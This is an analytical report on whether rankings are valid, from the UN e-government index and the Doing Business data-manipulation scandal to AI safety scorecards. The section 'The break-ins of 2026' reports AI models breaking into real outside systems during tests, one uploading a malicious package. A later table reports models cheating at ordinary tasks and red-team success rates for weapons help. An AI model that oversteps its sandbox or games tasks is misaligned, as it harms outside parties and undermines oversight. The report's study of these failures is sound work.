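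The researcher also has to check whether the score and the result share any components. If both include the number of internet users, they will correlate regardless of what governments do, so the researcher has to remove that figure from one of them.

Finally, a change in the score should come before a change in the result. A simple model for checking this is:

$$y_{i,t+1} = a_i + g_t + \beta s_{it} + \delta w_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

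Here $y_{i,t+1}$ is country $i$'s result in the next period, $s_{it}$ is its current score, $w_{it}$ is its income and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The fixed effect $a_i$ accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of honest administration. The fixed effect $g_t$ accounts for events that affected every country that year, such as a pandemic. If $\beta$ is clearly positive, countries whose scores rose went on to get better results. The researcher should then check whether today's result predicts the next score, because results may influence scores instead.

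### Do people use the services?

The most favourable evidence for the EGDI concerns people's use of online government services. Yera, Arbelaitz and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of e-Government adoption in Europe*, analysed 767,691 survey responses from 26 European countries between 2009 and 2015. Their index of use compares two groups: people who had found information, downloaded forms and returned them online, and people who had done none of these. They then checked how closely their ranking of countries matched the UN's.

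The comparison used Kendall's tau, the share of country pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.72 for the EGDI, so the two rankings had about 86 percent of the 325 pairs in the same order. For the Online Services Index alone, it was 0.67, or about 84 percent.

This seems to support the UN's scores, but Yera and colleagues did not control for income. Oddly, the full EGDI matched use slightly better than its online services component did. This may be because the EGDI includes the number of internet users, and people who are not online cannot use a government website. With 26 countries, the difference is so small that it is only a hint.

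The largest mismatches were Italy and Belgium, which ranked eight and seven places higher in the EGDI than in actual use. Italian use was still low in 2025, when 57.7 percent of Italians aged 16 to 74 used a public authority's website or app, the third-lowest share in the EU, according to Eurostat's *E-government services used by 72% of people in the EU* (2026). The share was 98.0 percent in Denmark and 24.1 percent in Romania. The definition of use is broad and includes people who only looked up an office's opening hours.

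In *Does e-government performance actually boost citizen use?*, Ma and Zheng (2018) surveyed over 28,000 citizens in 32 European countries. They used a more demanding method, a multilevel model, which separates differences between people from differences between countries. Contrary to what the UN would hope, citizens of countries with better-performing e-government made less use of online information and services, and there was no significant link with online participation. It's hard to believe that better websites drive people away. The finding is also less firm than the number of citizens suggests, because the study could compare the performance of only 32 countries. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high score as evidence of use.

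Even a very high correlation between a score and a result can arise just because both rose over time. Molnár's *Measuring E-Government and E-Participation* reports a correlation of 0.92 between the EGDI and use, and concludes that citizens of countries with more developed e-government deal with the authorities online more often. But the calculation uses five averages for the whole EU between 2008 and 2018, when both figures were rising, so it doesn't compare countries. Numbering the five periods from 1 to 5 and correlating those numbers with use gives 0.99, which is higher than the correlation between the EGDI and use.

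### Corruption, trust and satisfaction

Basyal, Poudyal and Seo's *Does E-government reduce corruption?* (2018) found no statistical evidence that e-government reduced corruption in 176 countries from 2003 to 2014, after controlling for income, inflation, political stability, government effectiveness and political freedoms. One reason to expect a reduction is that when services are online, officials who never meet applicants have fewer chances to ask for bribes. Effective government, political stability and wealth were associated with less corruption.

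*A Panel Data Analysis of Factors Implicating SDG16 Attainment* (Pérez-Morote, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows how a relationship can weaken as the method improves. The study followed 27 European countries from 2010 to 2022 and estimated how trust in public institutions and control of corruption changed with the share of people using e-government. Every version of the model also included income, unemployment and several other factors. The table gives the estimated change in trust and in control of corruption, in points out of 100, for each additional percentage point of users.

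| Model | Trust | Control of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| All observations pooled | 0.245 | 0.156 |
| Random country effects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Country fixed effects | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Country and year fixed effects | 0.029 | 0.008 |

In the first model, a share of users ten percentage points higher was associated with about 2.5 more points of trust. In the last model, the same difference was associated with 0.3 more points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.5 to 2.1. A modest benefit is still possible, but most of the apparent effect came from lasting differences between countries. Average income was nearly twice as high in the countries and years with the most users as in those with the fewest. The last model also included the UN's participation, telecommunications and human capital indices, none of which had a significant positive effect on trust or corruption control.

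The study measures trust in European institutions such as the European Commission, which don't run the national websites people use. Its summary statistics also contain at least one impossible number, since they show one variable varying more than twice as much within countries as overall.

Other researchers, also using fixed effects, have found less corruption where the EGDI rose, so the question remains open. Honest government could also lead to good websites. Seri, Bianchi and Matteucci (2013) concluded in *Diffusion and usage of public e-services in Europe* that a public sector free of corruption was an important precondition for supplying online services and getting people to use them.

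Researchers have had much less data on public satisfaction. Yera and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 international benchmarking studies from 2001 to 2016, none of which measured whether citizens were satisfied with the services or used and benefited from them. Trust is a poor substitute for satisfaction because people may distrust a government for its policies and still find its tax website excellent.

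### When the score contains the result

Two thirds of the EGDI consists of telecommunications and human capital, which both track national income. This makes many correlations with the EGDI circular. If the three components varied equally and were uncorrelated, the EGDI would still have a correlation of 0.58 with human capital, because human capital is a third of it. A researcher who reported this as a link between e-government and better schooling would only be describing how the index is calculated.

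Seri and colleagues declined to use the EGDI as their outcome because it includes two of the things most likely to explain it, so they used the EU benchmark instead. The choice mattered because the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51 in 2010 across the 25 countries that appeared in both. Durkiewicz (2025) notes in *Measure With Care! An Integrative Perspective of EU Digital Government Benchmarking* that different measures of digital government can still give incompatible results for the same countries. A researcher should therefore choose in advance both the ranking and the result to test it against.

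The overlap is worst for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set for 2030. The goals include education and access to communications technology, so a country with good schools and phone networks scores well on both the e-government ranking and the goals.

Osman and Zablith (2020), in *Re-evaluating electronic government development index to monitor the transformation*, treat telecommunications and human capital as resources, and the Online Services Index as a stand-in for progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Using the UN's scores for 193 countries in 2014, 2016 and 2018, they report that performance on the goals declined because countries used their resources less efficiently. But they had no separate figures for poverty, hunger or health, so the decline they measured was in online services scores relative to telecommunications and human capital scores.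 A government could reverse that decline by adding features to its portal, even if poverty stayed the same.

A cleaner test would compare the Online Services Index alone with a result that websites could plausibly affect, such as how many days it takes to receive a pension after applying.

### South Korea's data-centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, disabled 709 government systems, a figure officials had first put at 647. The systems included the main public services portal, postal banking and mobile identity cards, and some stayed down for weeks. The fire also destroyed an online drive that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no outside backup.

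Less than 14 months later, South Korea came first in the UN survey. EconoTimes reported that its interior minister said the result reflected capabilities built over several years, and that officials pointed to mobile IDs as one of the country's strengths. South Korea's score for online services fell slightly, but nobody has linked this to the fire.

The UN's method makes such an outage easy to miss because researchers record whether a feature is there when they look. A service that fails for three weeks in a two-year cycle works 97 percent of the time, so a single visit would probably find nothing wrong. Seri and colleagues had already complained in 2013 that the EU and UN benchmarks did not account for technical reliability and left out tools for handling public emergencies.

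The Pulse Internet Resilience Index, from the non-profit Internet Society, would not have helped. It is about how well a country's internet withstands disruption, and the EGDI is one of its inputs, on the reasoning that good online government leads to more local internet traffic. South Korea's high EGDI therefore raises its resilience score, despite the fire. Using the index to show that countries with a high EGDI are more resilient would also be circular.

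One fire is not enough to show that South Korea's e-government is bad. Other governments may keep their files just as carelessly and have had better luck. A country with nothing online can't have an outage, so counting outages would favour the least developed systems. A fair comparison would divide the hours of disruption by the number of services online.

For each of five essential services, the UN could ask governments how long the worst outage of the past two years lasted and when staff last restored the service from a backup kept at another site. Some governments would decline to answer or would overstate their performance, but journalists usually notice long outages, so researchers could check the worst cases.

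### What counts as a result for an AI developer

Harmful incidents are the most obvious result to compare with a safety grade, but also the hardest to use. Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year and discloses 8, while company B has 20 and discloses 2. Judged by disclosed incidents, company B looks four times as safe as company A, even though it had twice as many incidents. Since the AI Safety Index rewards disclosure, companies with better grades may well have more incidents on record, as will companies with more users.

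The incidents that matter most are also very rare. Suppose a careless company causes a disaster once every 10 years on average, and a careful one once every 20. A researcher would have to watch both for about 230 years before the expected difference became statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Near misses are more common and would give an answer sooner, but companies can hide them even more easily.

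Outside tests of models avoid the problem of disclosure, because the tester produces the evidence. However, their results still don't directly measure harm. Gray Swan found success rates for chemical weapons attacks of 1.4 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95 percent chance against Neon. If a company closed suspicious accounts after five attempts, it would give much better protection than either figure implies, but a test of the model alone would not measure that protection.

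Audit findings could eventually be a better check on scores than incidents or tests, but the mandatory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. If auditors check only whether a company kept its own promises, a company that promised very little could pass easily.

Whichever result a researcher picks, nine companies are very few. The smallest correlation that passes the 5 percent test with nine cases is:

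$$r = \frac{2.365}{\sqrt{2.365^2 + 7}} \approx 0.67$$

Here 2.365 is the standard threshold for a sample of this size. Controlling for one other factor, such as company size, raises the minimum significant correlation to 0.71. If the true correlation between grades and results were a respectable 0.5, a study of nine companies would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 29 companies. A finding of "no significant relationship" would therefore be very weak evidence against the grades.

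### The break-ins of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The cases were disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, soon after the July grades. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

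Meta and Google then confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The table sets these beside the grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Confirmed break-ins |
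|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (1st) | C+ | D+ | Four incidents |
| Google DeepMind | C (3rd) | C+ | D | Three companies entered |
| Meta | D+ (4th) | D+ | F | One company entered |

Companies with better grades disclosed more of these break-ins, and the five lowest-ranked companies disclosed none. There are better explanations for this than that the lowest-ranked companies are the safest. A model can't escape from a cybersecurity test that its developer never runs, and companies get credit on the index for running such tests. A weaker model may not be able to break into anything. A company may also have had break-ins that it missed because it didn't monitor its tests, or that it found but didn't publish.

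A fairer measure would be break-ins per thousand test runs, along with how long the developer took to notice and whether it found the problem itself. If one company had four incidents in 10,000 runs and another had one in 500, the second would have the worse record. Companies could publish the number of runs without revealing anything sensitive about the tests.

The disclosures came after the panel's evidence deadline, as a test of prediction requires. But some of the break-ins may have happened before the panel gave its grades, so a researcher should use the date each break-in happened rather than the date it was disclosed. An incident that the panel already knew about can't serve as a test, because it may have affected the grades.

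The break-ins fit the low grades every company got for existential safety, the domain about keeping powerful systems under control. The institute's reviewers could reasonably say they had warned of this. But because every company got a low grade, nobody can check whether companies with high grades would have done better.

### Grades beside model tests

Gray Swan's four newest model reports, all from November 2026, cover two OpenAI models and two Google DeepMind models. The last row of the table below comes from Artificial Analysis, which measured how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It published the results in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). A higher figure is better on the safety index but worse on every test. A range covers two models from the same company.

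| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Attempts that got help with chemical weapons | – | 1.4–2.3% | 5.7% |
| Attempts that got help with biological weapons | – | 2.9–3.3% | 6.2% |
| Runs in which the model cheated at an ordinary task | – | 0.8–1.1% | 8.0–18.6% |
| Unknown answers on which the model guessed | 50% | 59% | 4–11% |

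OpenAI did better than Google DeepMind on all three of Gray Swan's measures, as it did in the AI Safety Index. This is weak support for the index, because two companies would fall in the same order by chance half the time, and the three measures are not independent confirmations, since they test the same few models. Perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six with three companies and one time in 24 with four, so it takes at least four companies for perfect agreement to pass a 5 percent test.

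The guessing test almost reverses the order. Google DeepMind's models were by far the least likely to guess, and OpenAI's was the most likely. That doesn't refute the index either. Making up facts is a real fault, but few of the index's indicators have much to do with it. Reviewers wouldn't have expected a good whistleblowing policy, for example, to prevent it.

Models from one company can also differ widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, a wider gap than the one between Neon and either OpenAI model. A researcher who could choose which Google model to include could therefore influence how bad the company looks. The fair approach is to set a rule beforehand, such as taking the model with the most users.

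Artificial Analysis' new Safety Index tests closed models through the developer's own service, but it runs models with published weights on local machines, without the safety filters a provider might add. This is realistic, because a determined attacker could do the same. However, several of the companies at the bottom of the AI Safety Index, including DeepSeek and Mistral, publish their weights. If they also came last in the test, openness might explain part of the agreement between the two indexes, much as wealth does for countries. Gray Swan was also among the organisations that supported the list of risks behind the test, so its tracker and the new index are not entirely independent.

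Using models instead of companies as the unit gives more data, but models from the same company are not independent. Suppose testers have results for six models from each of nine companies, and half of the variation in the results comes from differences between companies. The 54 models would then provide only about as much information as 15 independent ones.

Comparing grades with test results would be more convincing if the publisher published its predictions in advance. The predictions should leave out the "current harms" domain, which already includes model tests, and should use changes in scores as well as their levels. In the July edition, for example, Meta's overall score rose while xAI's and DeepSeek's fell sharply. If the grades reflect how carefully companies build their models, Meta's next models should improve more on misuse tests than xAI's and DeepSeek's.

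The Future of Life Institute could publish three such predictions with every edition, naming the companies, the test and the date. After five editions, or about two and a half years, it would have 15. If the predictions were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, 12 or more would come true by luck less than 2 percent of the time.

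## Keeping the scorer independent

A careful method doesn't protect a ranking if someone can change the results after the scorers have finished. This happened in two editions of the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by their business regulations. The case is relevant to the UN's e-government ranking because both institutions belong to the states they rank, and governments set targets for their place in both rankings. Doing Business was also inspected far more closely than any e-government ranking is known to have been, so the lack of a similar scandal in e-government is only weak evidence that nothing similar has happened.

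### How China kept its place

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had gone wrong. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In October 2017 the draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China had improved, but countries close to it had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, and the Bank was in the middle of sensitive negotiations with its member states, including China, about increasing its capital. A day after the team had approved the report for printing, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met its leaders to discuss how China's rank could be raised. Over the next few days, staff and managers considered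 three methods:

- **Adding Hong Kong's data to China's.** This would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons.
- **Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai.** The same rule would have raised other countries too, so China would have gained little.
- **Changing individual answers.** Staff made three answers more favourable, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by almost one point and its rank returned to 78th.

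The team looked for answers that were open to reasonable doubt and that it could change without affecting other countries. One concerned a law that only China had. It is much easier to bend a judgment about one country's law than a general rule, because bending a general rule also benefits that country's rivals. The scores were also so close together that a change of less than one point was enough to move a country seven places.

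The 2020 edition had three more altered results.

| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Effect on the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three answers, in its favour | 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Answers on debts and tax, in its favour | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Answer on tax, to match Saudi Arabia's | No change in rank |
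| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Left out reforms on three topics | Dropped off the list of most improved countries |

According to Machen and colleagues, the 2020 changes came from Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was by then a director at the Bank. He first sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were real. When the employee confirmed they were, the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score instead. Weeks before publication, Djankov also introduced a new way of scoring investor protection after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change affected many other countries.

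Those accused dispute much of this. Djankov said he had no part in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators found emails that contradicted him. He defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms, saying he distrusted its government. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered any change, and Kim suggested that his aides might have taken a request for information as an instruction.

Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*. The IMF's board took up the inquiry within a week (IMF, 2021). In October 2021 the board said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and reaffirmed its confidence in her.

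### Why nobody stopped it

The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, reports on interviews with 15 members of the team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so. They feared retaliation if they complained. They reported the changes in June 2020, after Djankov had left the Bank and more than two and a half years after the first change.

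The auditors also counted 112 changes that staff made to three editions after sending the draft around the Bank for comment. Nine of these lacked an adequate written reason, the same nine that the team eventually reported. Each edition used about 490,000 data points, so a random check of 1,000 would have had about a 0.6 percent chance of finding any of China's three altered answers, but someone who read the 53 late changes to the 2018 edition would have seen all three.

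Any scorecard's publisher can copy this check by freezing the scores, recording every later change with a reason, and having someone outside the team read the list of changes. UN DESA doesn't publish its late corrections to the e-government scores, so outsiders can't run the same check on its survey.

The governments being ranked can also apply pressure. In *Doing Business*, a review by six outside economists, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) report that World Bank staff described several countries where they believed officials had told local experts how to answer. The Doing Business rankings relied on lawyers, accountants and similar professionals for data, and some topics in some countries had only one or two of them. Machen and colleagues did not accuse any government of improper conduct. None of the cases staff described is publicly documented, so nobody knows how common they were.

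The Bank had also sold advice on improving Doing Business scores to several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. Alfaro and colleagues call this "an apparent conflict of interest". A higher score made the Bank's advice look effective. In a January 2019 speech in Saudi Arabia, Djankov had predicted that the Bank's help would improve the country's results. Machen and colleagues list this among his possible motives, along with the value of the Saudi contracts. They warn that such contracts can look like payment for a better rank, but they do not report a country buying one.

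### The end of the ranking and its successor

Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, had raised concerns before the inquiry. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he says events proved him right about how easy the rankings were to manipulate. A review panel had already recommended dropping the overall ranking in 2013. Alfaro and colleagues repeated the advice, partly because a ranking encourages interference, but wanted to keep and improve the underlying data.

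The World Bank corrected the altered results in December 2020, as ThePrint reported, after China's rank had been wrong for more than three years. It ended the whole publication on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, has safeguards against most of these failures. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that B-READY gives no overall score and instead places countries in five equal groups on each of ten topics and three broader themes. For expert data, the team normally consults three to five experts per questionnaire and uses the median answer, so one expert under pressure has little influence. The team also has written procedures, a record of changes to the data, and its own ethics specialists. According to the World Bank, B-READY also shares the schedule of its meetings with governments.

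Some weaknesses remain. Governments can complete the questionnaires too, and although their answers don't count toward the score, the team asks the experts to reconsider when the two disagree. A government can therefore get an unfavourable answer re-examined, while a mistake in its favour may go unnoticed. The Bank says that all the detailed data is public, but its reproducibility check of the 2025 report relied partly on data that outsiders need permission to use. Alfaro and colleagues also recommended a permanent outside review board and a ban on selling advice about the scores, but the Bank's summary of its safeguards includes neither.

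### Who ranks e-government

Kromidha uses the term "donor-benchmarker duality" for cases where an organisation both helps a country with e-government and grades the result. The UN did both in the Balkans, through separate bodies. Kromidha could not find a government that had refused such help, perhaps because an evaluator is an obvious source of advice on how to score well.

Between 2004 and 2010, the UN scores of the three countries that received the most help per person rose by 24 to 42 percent. The scores of the other three, which received little or no help, rose by 12 to 19 percent. The UN may have favoured the countries it had helped, but the help may also have worked, or countries with low scores may have been catching up. Croatia, which received no help, still had the highest score of the six in 2010. There is no sign of favouritism, but a sample of six countries is probably too small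 to show it.

UN DESA has a less obvious conflict of interest because it ranks the member states that its parent organisation answers to. Its main protection is that the two researchers who score each country are not allowed to share their findings with that country's officials. A government that wanted a better result would have a better chance of influencing the later reviews by senior staff. In the Doing Business affair, the answers were also altered after the ordinary scoring was over.

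The consultancies have a commercial interest. Capgemini measures e-government for the European Commission, and national governments can hire it to improve theirs. Kromidha says Capgemini and Ernst & Young could profit this way, and distinguishes their motives from the UN's. Accenture, which used to publish its own ranking, was in a similar position. Heeks had already pointed out that organisations may publish benchmarks to win e-government business.

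A consultancy can benefit without falsifying anything, by choosing indicators that match the services it sells. A government with a low score then becomes a potential customer. This risk is limited because the Commission pays for the work, so Capgemini has to satisfy someone other than the governments it might advise. As a further safeguard, each country's score could appear beside a list of any contracts its government has had with the firm in the past three years. Readers could then check whether clients' scores rise faster than those of similar countries.

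### Campaigners as graders

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index and also campaigns for stricter AI policy. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Companies earn credit in the index for endorsing that statement, for answering the institute's survey, and for their conduct toward AI safety laws. These are three of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A+ on these three would raise a company's overall score by about 0.22, which is less than the gap between any two of the top four companies but more than several of the gaps between lower-ranked companies.

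The Future of Life Institute also chooses the reviewers. It says it selected them for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't define a conflict. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, founded Evitable, also an advocacy group. Encode supported Elon Musk's attempt in court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI still received the second-best governance grade in July 2026, so there is no obvious sign that Encode's position in the case lowered its grade.

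Averaging the grades limits one reviewer's influence. Suppose four people grade a domain and one marks a company a full letter too low. The domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04. If the same reviewer did this in all six domains, the overall score would fall by 0.25, enough to have lowered the July 2026 grades of four of the nine companies. A median would give more protection. With three Cs and an F, the average is 1.5, or a D+, while the median is still a C.

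Neither an average nor a median corrects a bias that most of the panel shares. The World Bank had a reason to please particular countries, whereas a group that campaigns for regulation benefits when the whole industry looks unsafe. The likely bias here would therefore lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order, so a sceptical reader has more reason to doubt that Anthropic deserves only a C+ than to doubt that it belongs ahead of Meta. The institute could test for this bias by publishing the domain scores with and without the reviewers who lead advocacy groups.

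The institute's other main defence is that it publishes its evidence and declares where some of it came from. SaferAI supplied material on safety frameworks, and the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who want to report risks, helped with the research on whistleblowing policies. All three groups have views about how companies should behave, but readers can check the linked evidence and disagree.

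The index's methodology doesn't mention who pays for the index. Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it far more in 2021. xAI's F suggests that Musk's gift has not made the company's grading more lenient. Still, these facts should appear beside the grades so that readers don't have to look for them. The institute asks companies in its survey about their ties to outside testers, and it could answer the same questions about itself and its panel.

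### Testers with customers

Gray Swan sells security products and testing, and AI developers are among its customers. It benefits when models look easy to attack, but it also has a reason to be lenient with developers that pay it. Gray Swan runs its tests on every model it covers, so it would be hard to favour one developer without this showing in the results. But it also writes the tests and decides when to replace them. Each model report should therefore state whether the developer is a customer and whether it saw any of the tests beforehand.

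Industry partners helped Artificial Analysis decide what to measure by identifying the harms that concerned them most, according to its launch article. The supporters of the accompanying list of risks include model developers such as Microsoft, NVIDIA, AI21 and NAVER. Companies could use such a role to keep embarrassing subjects out. The first version omits bias, manipulation and data privacy, though for the sensible reason that the right answer on these subjects depends on judgment or context. Artificial Analysis plans to add them later, and whether it does will be a better test of its independence than the present list. Four of the five evaluations are public, so others can run similar tests and compare the results.

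SaferAI's conflict is closer to the World Bank's, since it helped G42 write a safety framework and then ranked it third. SaferAI disclosed this, and anyone can compare its scores with the quotations it published for each criterion. This transparency is good protection against a falsified score. But a company advised by SaferAI will naturally write a framework that fits SaferAI's criteria, and transparency protects less well against that. An outside scorer should rate any company that SaferAI has advised.

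### Corrections without lobbying

Companies need some way to correct mistakes, but showing them their grades before publication also invites them to argue for better ones. After the Doing Business inquiry, Machen and colleagues recommended keeping rankings within the team until the report was final. An easy compromise is possible for the AI Safety Index, because its staff finish gathering the evidence before the panel grades it. At that point, before there are any grades to lobby over, the institute could send each company its own evidence sheet, allow two weeks for factual corrections, and publish the replies.

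The institute's methodology describes no such step, although companies can submit information through the survey. After publication, readers can send corrections to an address on the Future of Life Institute website. It would be more useful to publish a list of corrections that shows the date, the old and new text, and whether the change affected a grade. For example, the July report gives the number of companies as both eight and nine, while the website gives only nine. That mistake is harmless, but readers need to know when a more serious one has been fixed.

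The table lists each scorecard's main conflict of interest, its best existing safeguard and the addition that would help most. Stanford's researchers depend on the companies for much of their information, which is a milder conflict than the other scorecards have.

| Scorecard | Main conflict | Best existing safeguard | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | The publisher and some reviewers campaign on AI policy | Different people gather and grade the evidence, which is public | Reviewers' declared interests and the range of their grades |
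| SaferAI's rating | Advised a company that it rated | A quotation and reasoning for each score | Outside scorers for companies it has advised |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Needs the companies' cooperation | Scores that readers can check against disclosures | A record of scores changed after companies objected |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Sells services to developers | Runs its own tests on the models | Customers named in each report |
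| Artificial Analysis' Safety Index | Model developers helped choose the harms | Four of five evaluations are public | A record of who proposed or opposed each harm |

SaferAI is best protected against a quietly altered score, because readers could see when a change didn't fit the quoted text. The AI Safety Index separates roles best, but its confidential grades make that separation hard to verify. The two testing firms are probably the least exposed to lobbying over a single result but the most to commercial pressure over what they test.

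A small scorecard team also needs somewhere to report pressure from its own managers. Few such teams will have an ethics office like the World Bank's, and Doing Business staff were afraid to use the Bank's. The publisher can instead name an outside person who receives complaints in confidence and can attach a note to the published results. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on whether they publish a whistleblowing policy, so it should publish one that covers its own staff and reviewers.
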